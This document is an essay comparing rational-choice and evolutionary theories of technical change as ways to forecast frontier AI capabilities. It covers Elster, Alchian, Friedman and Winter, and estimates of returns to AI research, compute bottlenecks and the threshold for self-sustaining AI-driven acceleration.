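# Rational-choice and evolutionary models of technical progress as forecasts of frontier AI capabilities

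## Two ways to explain technical change

Technical change is the making and modification of tools, including industrial processes and computer programs. Economists explain its pace and direction in two main ways. In rational-choice models, a firm estimates what each available improvement would cost and earn, then pays for the best one. In evolutionary models, new techniques come from many attempts, most of which fail and a few of which work well enough for others to copy.

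The choice between these accounts matters for forecasting artificial intelligence. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and governments and investors want to know what the next ones will be able to do. Forecasters who infer future capabilities from planned research budgets rely on the decision account, while those who extrapolate from past improvements, expecting experiments to keep producing new ones at the usual rate, are closer to the account of repeated trials. The two methods can agree for years and then diverge when chips run short or a rival publishes an unexpected result.

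### Choice, good-enough choice and selection

In *Explaining Technical Change*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1983) treats the contrast philosophically. He sets out the main methods of scientific explanation, then applies them to neoclassical, evolutionary and Marxist theories of technology, with a chapter on Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who put the innovating entrepreneur at the centre of capitalism. Elster distinguishes technical change as rational choice among feasible improvements from technical change as trial and error, in which modifications accumulate without anyone having chosen the end point.

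Rational choice is a form of intentional explanation, which explains an action by what the actor wanted and believed. A commuter takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and thinks it will rain. The explanation holds even if it doesn't rain, because it depends only on her aim and her belief. Maximising is a stricter idea, in which the actor compares every available option and takes the best. A traveller who lists all the day's flights to Lisbon and books the cheapest is maximising. Satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon coined, means stopping at the first option that is good enough. A driver who wants to park within five minutes' walk of a shop satisfices by taking the first space inside that radius, even though there may be a nearer one.

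Selection does not require intention. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the American economist Armen Alchian gives the example of plants that grow on the sunny side of a building. Leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, so most of the foliage ends up on that side, as if the plant had planned it.

Applied to research, these ideas give two models. In a rational-choice model, firms choose how much research to fund and in what direction so as to maximise expected return, given payoffs they know or can estimate. In an evolutionary model, progress comes from trying variants, keeping those that test well and copying them, without knowing in advance which is best. Satisficing falls somewhere between the two, because a satisficing firm has aims but its results depend on where it started looking and when it stopped. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter later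 built satisficing into an evolutionary simulation of competing firms.

### Where rational choice stops short of a prediction

Elster gave two reasons why a theory that explains actions by aims and beliefs may not let an observer predict what a firm will do next, even if every firm is rational and the observer knows what each one wants.

In a strategic interaction, each actor's best choice depends on what the others choose. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Some situations have several equilibria. If everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, and vice versa, so knowing that drivers are rational isn't enough to predict which side they use.

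Research can have the same structure. Suppose two laboratories each pick one of two research directions, and common tools and suppliers mean they benefit from picking the same one. Each earns 3 if both take direction A, 2 if both take direction B, and nothing if they split. Both choosing A is an equilibrium. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, even though it leaves each of them worse off, because a laboratory that switched to A on its own would fall from 2 to zero. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the laboratories reach, but an early accident or a public announcement might. The best-known application to AI is models of races between laboratories, in which each laboratory chooses its speed and caution in response to its rivals.

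Elster's other reason is uncertainty that a firm cannot express as probabilities. A firm that knows the probabilities can compute an expected return, $\sum_i p_i v_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $v_i$ its value, and compare it with the cost. A project that costs 10 million dollars and earns 100 million if it works is worth funding, on average, whenever its chance of success exceeds 10 per cent. Suppose, however, that competent engineers put the chance anywhere between 2 and 50 per cent, and that no record of similar projects narrows the range. The expected return could then be anywhere between 2 and 50 million dollars, so the formula can justify either funding the project or refusing it.

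Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers cannot assign well-founded probabilities to the outcomes, or cannot list the outcomes at all. Research is especially prone to the second problem, because a full list of what an inquiry might find would already contain much of what it is meant to discover. Without probabilities, a cautious firm can still choose the option whose worst result is least bad, and a bold firm the option whose best result is greatest. But these two rules often favor different projects, and rationality alone doesn't determine which rule to use. Rational-choice theory still excludes some choices, such as a project that does worse than another in every outcome, but these exclusions provide little basis for a forecast.

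### Alchian on order without foresight

Alchian had attacked the same assumption a generation before Elster, and he offered an alternative. He attributed uncertainty to imperfect foresight and to people's inability to solve problems with very many variables. Under uncertainty, he argued, each action has a distribution of possible results, and the distributions for different actions overlap. If one project has a higher average profit but a serious chance of heavy loss, and another has a lower average but little variation, neither can be said to maximise profit, because profit becomes a single number only after the event. The owner may prefer one distribution to the other, but economists had not agreed on a rule for such preferences. Choosing by the average, in Alchian's view, ignored the variance.

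The argument applies directly to rational-choice models of research, which usually take the average. How serious the problem is depends on the firm. A company with hundreds of small, independent projects can sensibly rely on averages, since good and bad luck roughly cancel, but a laboratory that puts most of a year's budget into one large training run can't count on this.

Alchian focused on the firm's results rather than its reasoning. Firms that make profits survive, whatever their motives, and firms that make losses disappear. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, which can fall far short of perfection, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if the whole field is loafing. As an illustration, he imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict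 that travellers will soon be moving only on that road, even though none of them knew it had petrol. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic moves there too, although no traveller has changed route.

The prediction is about the population of firms, and it can come true even if no individual firm changes. In Alchian's example, wages rise and every employer reports that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have relatively lower costs and survive more often. The industry's average ratio of labour to capital therefore falls, though a survey of employers would not detect this.

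He also warned against inferring foresight from success. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has prospered for a century might likewise just be lucky. To tell whether it was, one has to know how many firms started and how large and risky their bets were. The same caution applies to an AI company that has led its field for several years.

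Alchian started from pure chance, then added two kinds of deliberate behaviour, imitation and trial and error. Firms imitate whatever successful firms have in common, which produces conventional mark-ups and accounting ratios whose reasons nobody remembers. Because imitation is imperfect, some firms innovate by accident, and others then copy them. Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead firms to the best position. It can do so only if a firm can judge a trial by comparing it with the alternatives, and if every step towards the best position is an improvement. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, the firm also cannot make the comparison it needs to judge a trial.

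AI researchers can compare alternatives more easily than Alchian's firms can. They can train two versions of a small model on the same data and see which makes fewer errors. But they have no similar protection against settling on a design that small changes can't improve, even when a very different design would be better.

How common a practice becomes depends on the probability that somebody tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. Alchian saw no reason to assume that the best practices are also the most likely to be tried, so a forecaster who knows which method would win can still be wrong about when it will arrive.

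### Firms that behave as if they maximised

*One analogy can hide another* (2009) describes how evolutionary economists hail Alchian's paper as the revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a powerful defence of maximisation. The mainstream reading developed quickly. According to Norio Tokumaru in *Innovation and Organization*, Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that have come close to their best position, by luck or skill, survive in the long run. Economists could therefore predict the behaviour of the whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximise, even though they could not predict any single firm's behaviour in the short run.

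Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) made this into a general defence of unrealistic assumptions. In a passage that Evonomics reprints, he describes an expert billiard player who makes shots as though he could work out the angles from formulas at lightning speed. Nobody thinks the player does the calculation, but he would not be an expert unless he had some way of getting nearly the same result. On this view, the theory should be judged by whether firms act in the market as it predicts, so managers' denials that they maximise do not count against it. Friedman compared asking managers to testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties how they had lived so long.

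If Friedman is right, selection produces whatever a maximiser would have chosen, so the contrast between the two models matters much less for forecasting. There are two replies to him. The first comes from Edith Penrose, who objected in a 1952 article, summarised by Tokumaru, that firms change their surroundings as well as respond to them. Firms commonly respond to uncertainty by trying to remove its cause. To predict which firms will survive, an economist would have to know every reaction that a change sets off, and nobody does. Strategic interaction therefore makes the outcome of selection hard to predict, just as it leaves rational choice without a unique answer.

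In his 1964 reply, Sidney Winter argued that selection takes time and can work only if firms stay the same long enough for it to act on them. If a firm behaved at random from year to year, selection based on last year's profit would not favour any particular behaviour. Winter therefore distinguished an action from the rule that produces it, such as a rule for setting prices or for deciding how much to spend on research. In the model that Tokumaru describes, profitable firms reinvest and grow, unprofitable firms shrink, and the process stops when every remaining firm earns exactly zero profit. At that point, firms that follow a maximising rule may share the market with firms that follow other rules.

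Suppose one baker recalculates every morning how many loaves to bake, and another always bakes a hundred. At today's price of flour, a hundred is the best number, so the two earn the same and both stay in business. Then the price of flour doubles and the best number drops to seventy. The first baker adjusts that morning, while the second goes on baking a hundred until he closes or copies his neighbour. Years of competition had not driven him out of business because, at the old price, his results were just as good.

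Friedman's shortcut is therefore most reliable where many firms compete and conditions have long been stable, and least reliable just after a shock. Frontier AI has few competitors, and their chips, methods and rivals can change within months. There is little reason, then, to assume without evidence that these firms behave as if they maximised.

### What selection acts on in technology

Winter's argument requires something to persist and something to vary. In Alchian's theory, both are features of firms. But few frontier laboratories have gone out of business, so if selection shapes AI, it must work mainly on something smaller than a company.

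In *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (2008), the philosopher Philip Brey set out criteria for an evolutionary theory of technology. He took three core principles from biology: individuals vary, they pass on some of the variation, and some variants are fitter than others. He added three that matter less for the analogy, which are genes, mutation with recombination, and blindness, meaning that variation and selection happen without foresight or learning. He counts a theory of technology as weakly analogous to biology if it has at least two of the core principles, and strongly analogous if it has all three plus at least one of the others.

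By that standard, the historian George Basalla has a weakly evolutionary theory. His units are artefacts such as hammers and steam engines. He accepts variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, but insists that people both create new variants and choose among them on purpose, so the process resembles animal breeding more than natural selection. The economic historian Joel Mokyr prefers to use techniques, or sets of instructions for getting a result, as the units. A user tries a technique, judges the outcome and either uses it again or drops it. A technique reproduces when its user repeats it or someone else learns it.

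Mokyr's version suits AI better. A recipe for training a model is a set of instructions, recorded in code and published papers, and one laboratory can copy it from another without either of them failing. Mokyr also holds that techniques usually rest on "useful knowledge", which may be wrong, as when the theory of the four humours led physicians to bleed patients with fever. This knowledge influences what people try. The more reliable it is, the less blind their trials are, and the closer an evolutionary process comes to deliberate choice.

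In an evolutionary model of AI research, engineers may have goals, hunches and theories, but they cannot use these to determine beforehand which variant will turn out best.

### Four measures of AI progress

To compare the two models with events one needs numbers for the pace of AI, and forecasters mostly use four.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Companies can buy it, so it is the measure closest to the spending decisions in a rational-choice model. Laboratories often keep the figure secret, so outsiders must estimate it. It also leaves out the computing used for failed experiments and for answering users.

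Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs $10^{24}$ operations to reach a given score and a new one needs $10^{23}$, efficiency has risen tenfold. The compute-equivalent gain of a single improvement is the factor by which that improvement alone raises efficiency. This factor can change with model size and the target score, so a gain found in small experiments may be smaller or larger in a large training run.

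The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions or tasks. It places models and benchmarks on one scale. Roughly, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is $\sigma(a_b(\theta_m - d_b))$, where $\theta_m$ is the model's capability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $a_b$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Models can therefore be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. However, a point on the scale has no meaning outside it, and a model that excels at mathematics can get the same score as one that excels at writing code.

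A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates this time for each of a set of tasks, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve of its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes to do them. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear scoring, and the estimate becomes unreliable once a system can do nearly all of the longest ones.

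The ECI and the time horizon measure what AI models can do. A rise in either may come from more training compute, better methods or both, so neither provides much evidence about the two models of technical change unless it is read alongside the input figures.

### What the two models predict

A smooth upward line in any of these measures fits both models. Firms that raise their research budgets steadily will produce one, as the equations of research investment imply, and so will many small independent trials, because their luck averages out. The order of events is better evidence of which model applies. In a rational-choice model, research follows a change in prices or expected demand. In the theory of directed technical change, for example, relative prices and market sizes steer which kinds of improvement firms look for. In an evolutionary model, investment follows a variant that has already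 done well. An early design may also persist through lock-in, because adoption itself makes it cheaper or better to keep using.

A sudden shortage should be the best test of the two explanations, for the reason the two bakers illustrate. The key evidence is whether firms turned their research towards saving the scarce input before any of them had shown that it could be saved. The speed of their response is not enough to decide between the explanations, since a rational firm with long contracts may also respond late.

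The distribution of gains, meaning how the total improvement divides among separate innovations, must be interpreted with similar care. A firm that can rank its projects does the most valuable ones first, and the gains shrink as it works down the list. But a rational investor in risky projects will also have a few large successes and many failures, much as an evolutionary model predicts. Here the models differ on whether the firm's ranking identified the successes in advance.

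| | Rational-choice model | Evolutionary model |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | Follows research spending, which follows expected return; slows when the return falls | Follows the number of variants tried and the speed of testing and copying; may jump when a rare variant succeeds |
| **Direction** | Towards the improvement with the highest expected return; turns when prices or markets change | Towards variants close to existing designs; turns after a variant has tested well; lock-in possible |
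| **Response to a sudden shortage** | All affected firms soon redirect research to save the scarce input | Most firms keep their habits at first; those whose methods already use little of the input gain ground, and others copy them |
| **Distribution of gains** | Largest expected gains first, then smaller ones; advance rankings pick out the winners | A few variants supply most of the gain, in an order that advance rankings do not foresee |

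## The research-investment model and its calibration to AI

Forecasting AI from research budgets requires an estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces. Economists usually get this estimate from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Several groups have since fitted the equation to software and AI, but they disagree about whether AI research would speed up or dwindle once AI systems did most of it.

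### The Jones law of motion

In the notation of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, the law is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of $A$, the level of the technology, which for AI is usually algorithmic efficiency. $I$ is research input, such as the number of researchers at work, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well simultaneous effort adds up. If it equals 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they make progress less than twice as fast, for instance because two teams run the same experiment.

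The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. With a constant staff, efficiency can keep growing at the same percentage rate if $\beta$ is zero, but its growth slows over time if $\beta$ is positive. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal 1, and each year a fixed staff raises efficiency by an amount equal to its starting level. Efficiency doubles in the first year, but after ten years it is eleven times its starting level and growing at only 9 per cent a year.

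Steady growth therefore needs a growing research effort. If $g_A$ and $g_I$ are the growth rates of efficiency and research input, the right side of the law stays constant only when $\lambda g_I = \beta g_A$. It follows that

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I},$$

where $r$ is the return to research. With a return of 0.5, research input must quadruple for each doubling of efficiency. With a return of 2, it need grow by only about 41 per cent.

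The law describes what research yields, and a rational-choice model adds how much research firms will buy. In the simplest version, a firm looks one year ahead, values growth in efficiency at $v$ and pays $w$ for each unit of research. It maximises $v\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda} - wI$, and when $\lambda$ is below 1 the best budget is $wI = \lambda v g_A$, a fraction $\lambda$ of what the year's improvement is worth.

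Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1. If efficiency doubles and $v$ stays the same, the best research effort and the growth rate both fall to a quarter of their old levels. A rational firm that keeps raising its budget must therefore expect improvements to become much more valuable. That expectation depends on future demand and on what rivals release, so $v$ brings strategic interaction and deep uncertainty back into the forecast, and even precise estimates of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ would not remove them.

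### Estimates of the return to research

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the critical value of the return is 1. Research input is then proportional to efficiency, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Substituting $I = cA$ into the law gives a growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises with efficiency only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$.

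Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doublings need 6 and then 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 50 per cent more papers than the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, then a little over 1, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months, though in reality physical limits would prevent this. In general, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the previous one, which is 35 per cent longer at a return of $r = 0.7$ and 37 per cent shorter at $r = 3$.

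The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers record how many tests they run on proposed changes and estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Researchers can convert that gain into an equivalent amount of computing time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these figures to estimate a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing in the field, so each estimate rests on a single data point and an assumed starting distribution. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares later estimates with a new one for the efficiency of running AI models.

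| Domain | Central estimate of the return | Uncertainty | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.32, or 0.25 in a replication | not given | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Forethought |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given | Forethought |
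| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the software estimates are above 1, but several of the ranges extend below it. The estimates also measure different things. The computer-vision figure concerns the compute needed for training, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run them. Forethought puts the overall return at about 1 to 4, after allowing for gains these studies miss, such as better prompting and wholly new capabilities. Those allowances, each perhaps a factor of two, are largely based on judgement.

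The estimated return also depends on how research input is measured. Chess research could mean the work of a few engine developers or of everyone who studies game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, which lowers the estimated return. Erdil and colleagues require, at a minimum, that the law fit the record better with a given measure than with $\lambda = 0$, which makes research effort irrelevant. They found that often no available measure passes this test. Effort may still matter, but its effect is hard to detect because inputs and outputs tend to rise together, leaving little independent variation to study. On past data, though, a forecaster who extends the efficiency trend will often do about as well as one who also counts researchers.

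The chess record doesn't favour a rational-choice explanation either. Its measure of research effort is a count of trials, and its efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. The Jones law can describe a project that tests many small changes just as well as one that follows a plan.

### Adding AI to the research workforce

AI systems currently do only some of the research, so the critical value of 1 doesn't directly apply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this intermediate case. Algorithmic efficiency $A$ and training compute together determine capability $C$. Capability raises research effort $R$, which also depends on human researchers, the compute they use for experiments and the compute that runs AI assistants. Research effort further raises algorithmic efficiency, creating a feedback loop.

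They ask when this loop would produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up even though human labour, compute and other outside inputs have stopped growing. Suppose efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Capability rises by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ per cent, where $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the elasticity of capability to efficiency. Research effort then rises by $\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ per cent. With the exponents of the Jones law, the absolute amount of new efficiency found each year changes by

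$$(1-\beta) + \lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

per cent. The growth rate rises only if this exceeds the original 1 per cent, because otherwise efficiency has grown by more than the yearly addition to it. Subtracting $1-\beta$ and dividing by $\beta$, which is positive, gives the condition

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

In words, the product of three factors must exceed 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. When automated researchers do all the research and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency supplies 1 per cent more of them, the last two factors multiply to 1, so the condition is just that the return to research exceeds 1.

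The elasticities can change, so passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. If training requires two processes and AI speeds up only one, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the cost, so progress speeds up only temporarily. AI systems might also become much better at optimising code without becoming much more useful in the rest of the economy. Research would then accelerate, but most users would notice little.

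### The calibration and its weak inputs

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1. They use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they assume that research effort also triples, because staff at the leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year.

To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, the calibration defines capability, $C$, as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a one-point rise in ECI raises the logarithm of $C$ by one. A regression of ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute gives a slope of about 6.5. If a gain in efficiency raises capability as much as an equal proportional gain in compute, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. This equivalence is doubtful where efficiency gains depend on the scale of training.

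The remaining factor, the response of research effort to capability, has to exceed

$$\frac{1}{1\times 6.5}\approx 0.15,$$

or roughly 15 per cent more research productivity for each extra ECI point. To see whether AI systems are that useful, the economists took the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent Claude Code, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed no uplift at the start, since studies from that time did not show a clear benefit and one found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. For the end they used the roughly fourfold uplift that Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is $\ln 4/16$, or about 9 per cent per point.

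On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength needed to reach the threshold, which would have taken a nearly twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points. But the comparison mixes models, because the survey concerned Mythos Preview and the score gap ends with Opus 4.8. It also relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

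Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the effect on research as a whole. Researchers' salaries are, by one estimate, about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's elasticity is also a third, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3 per cent per ECI point. Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. This is evidence of better judgement, but it can't be converted into a percentage per ECI point.

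Averaging over 16 points also conceals any recent increase in the response. If the uplift had gone from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, the current response would be about 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent is a reason to doubt that self-sustaining acceleration had begun by September 2026. But they expect that the response is rising, so the figure is a poor guide to when such acceleration might begin.

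Higher estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress would weaken even that conclusion, and could change it, without any new evidence on how useful AI is to researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses recent estimates in which software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, a more than sixfold gain each year. If research effort still triples, the return is about 1.7 and the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, almost exactly the reported uplift. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of tenfold progress a year that includes improvements at every stage of development, which would put the threshold near 7 per cent.

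Growth in research effort is uncertain too, mainly because laboratories don't publish how much they spend on inference (running trained models) for research. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share can't have started above 1 per cent. If inference averaged 5 per cent of research spending over that half-year and everything else kept tripling annually, research effort grew by about 1.5 a year in natural logarithms, compared with 1.1 for tripling. With efficiency still tripling, the return would fall to about 0.7 and the threshold would rise to about 21 per cent. The 100-fold jump makes these figures only illustrative, because the ratio of growth rates measures the return only when growth is steady.

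### What spending shares can reveal

To combine staff, experiments and inference into one measure of research effort, an economist has to know how much each contributes. Cunningham and colleagues infer this from budgets, which requires assuming that laboratories choose rationally. A laboratory that produces a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will spend until the last dollar on chips contributes as much as the last dollar on staff, because otherwise it could do better by moving money from one to the other.

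Let $p_i$ be the price of input $i$ and $X_i$ its quantity. Cost minimisation makes $p_i$ proportional to the extra research that one more unit produces, $\partial R/\partial X_i$. If doubling all inputs doubles research effort, it follows that

$$\frac{p_iX_i}{\sum_j p_jX_j} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}\frac{X_i}{R}.$$

The left side is the input's share of spending and the right side is its elasticity. So a laboratory that spends 60 per cent of its research budget on experimental compute would get about 6 per cent more research effort from 10 per cent more compute.

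*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models a research team that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, and uses a machine for a task only if it produces more output per dollar than a person. A small improvement in machine intelligence speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of spending. If the share is 20 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement raises the rate of progress by 0.2 per cent. When research tasks complement one another, the share falls as machines improve at the tasks they already do, because spending shifts to the human tasks that limit progress. The share rises when machines take over new tasks. A low share may therefore mean that AI contributes little, or that it does a narrow range of work very cheaply.

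Cunningham and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate, in another way, the factor that the uplift survey was meant to supply. They write the response of research effort to capability as $\gamma S_K$, where $S_K$ is inference's share of research spending and $\gamma$ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. An older study of the trade-off between training and inference implies a $\gamma$ of about 0.15 to 0.3. At the upper value, inference would have to make up just over half of all research spending to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At the lower value, even a laboratory that spent its whole research budget on inference would narrowly miss it. The threshold therefore looks harder to reach than the uplift survey suggests, but this result relies on a dated estimate and assumes that laboratories divide their budgets well.

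Laboratories may not divide their spending between researchers and chips so that the last dollar is equally valuable in each use. A laboratory might hire a researcher partly to keep her from a rival, buy chips years ahead because it fears a shortage, or keep last year's ratio of staff to chips out of habit. More fundamentally, a research director who cannot put probabilities on what an experiment will find has no reliable way to equate these values.

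Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if laboratories do not minimise cost, their budgets still show what managers believe about the value of each input. The estimated return of about 1 would also change little, because staff and compute both grew about threefold a year, so their weighted average is about three whatever the weights. The weights matter when one input grows much faster than the others, as inference did in 2026. A laboratory could measure each input's contribution without assuming rationality by giving teams randomly varied amounts of compute and labour and comparing their results. It could also ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

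### Whether compute limits automated research

If AI supplied practically unlimited research labour while the stock of chips stayed fixed, continued progress would depend on how well extra labour could replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 2 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of compute to staff by about 2 per cent.

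When $\sigma$ is above 1, labour can substitute for compute well enough that fully automated research accelerates if the return exceeds 1. When $\sigma$ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, however many automated researchers there are. Acceleration then requires $\beta$ to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce explosive progress.

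They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared each laboratory's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories used much more of it per employee. The resulting $\sigma$ of 2.58 suggested that labour and compute were good substitutes.

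They then assumed that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Training runs had grown so fast that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each unit of compute became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

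We cannot tell from the data which assumption is better. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that fraction would have little effect on the estimates. If the true fraction changed, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one based on large experiments, because a fixed fraction implies that the number of such experiments never varied. The regression behind that estimate also has training compute on both sides, which helps explain its near-perfect fit. Both estimates also assume that laboratories minimised cost.

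Forethought offers several reasons why compute may be less of a limit than it seems. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Automated researchers could design experiments more carefully, catch bugs beforehand and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Work on prompting, or on the software that lets a model use tools, needs few large experiments.

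Whether reducing the compute needed per experiment solves the problem depends on how large experiments have to be. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms raise the effective size of experiments and of the largest training runs equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change. Learning from runs a thousandth of the size would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments, but this is a one-time gain. For further gains, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

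Past data is a limited guide to progress on fixed hardware, because most algorithmic progress took place while compute was growing quickly. Researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale, and these would run out sooner if the scale stopped changing. Forethought therefore lowers its estimated return from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed, a range in which progress could either accelerate or fizzle out. Epoch AI has similar doubts and does not consider the evidence for acceleration from software alone to be strong.

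Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, consider the opposite extreme, in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. In that case, halving growth in compute would also halve growth in METR's time horizon. When they add human labour as an input, growth in the time horizon still falls by about 45 per cent. This is a usable forecast of a chip shortage's effect, but it follows mostly from the assumption that labour matters little.

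### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

Tadepalli questions the Jones law's assumption that research labour is a single quantity. Under that assumption, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer-science students would be as good as the lead developer of the first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI systems cannot yet do at all. Capability is the share of tasks they can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

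Acceleration then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, automated tasks become nearly free, but the tasks still done by humans limit the pace of research. With improvements in capability alone, the laboratory spreads the same number of automated researchers over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each requirement, and the threshold for both is 1. The efficiency return is annual growth in the efficiency of running models (0.92, measured in logarithms) divided by growth in research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon with the distribution of human completion times in METR's tasks, and infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The horizon doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth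 to better software and the rest to more compute. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

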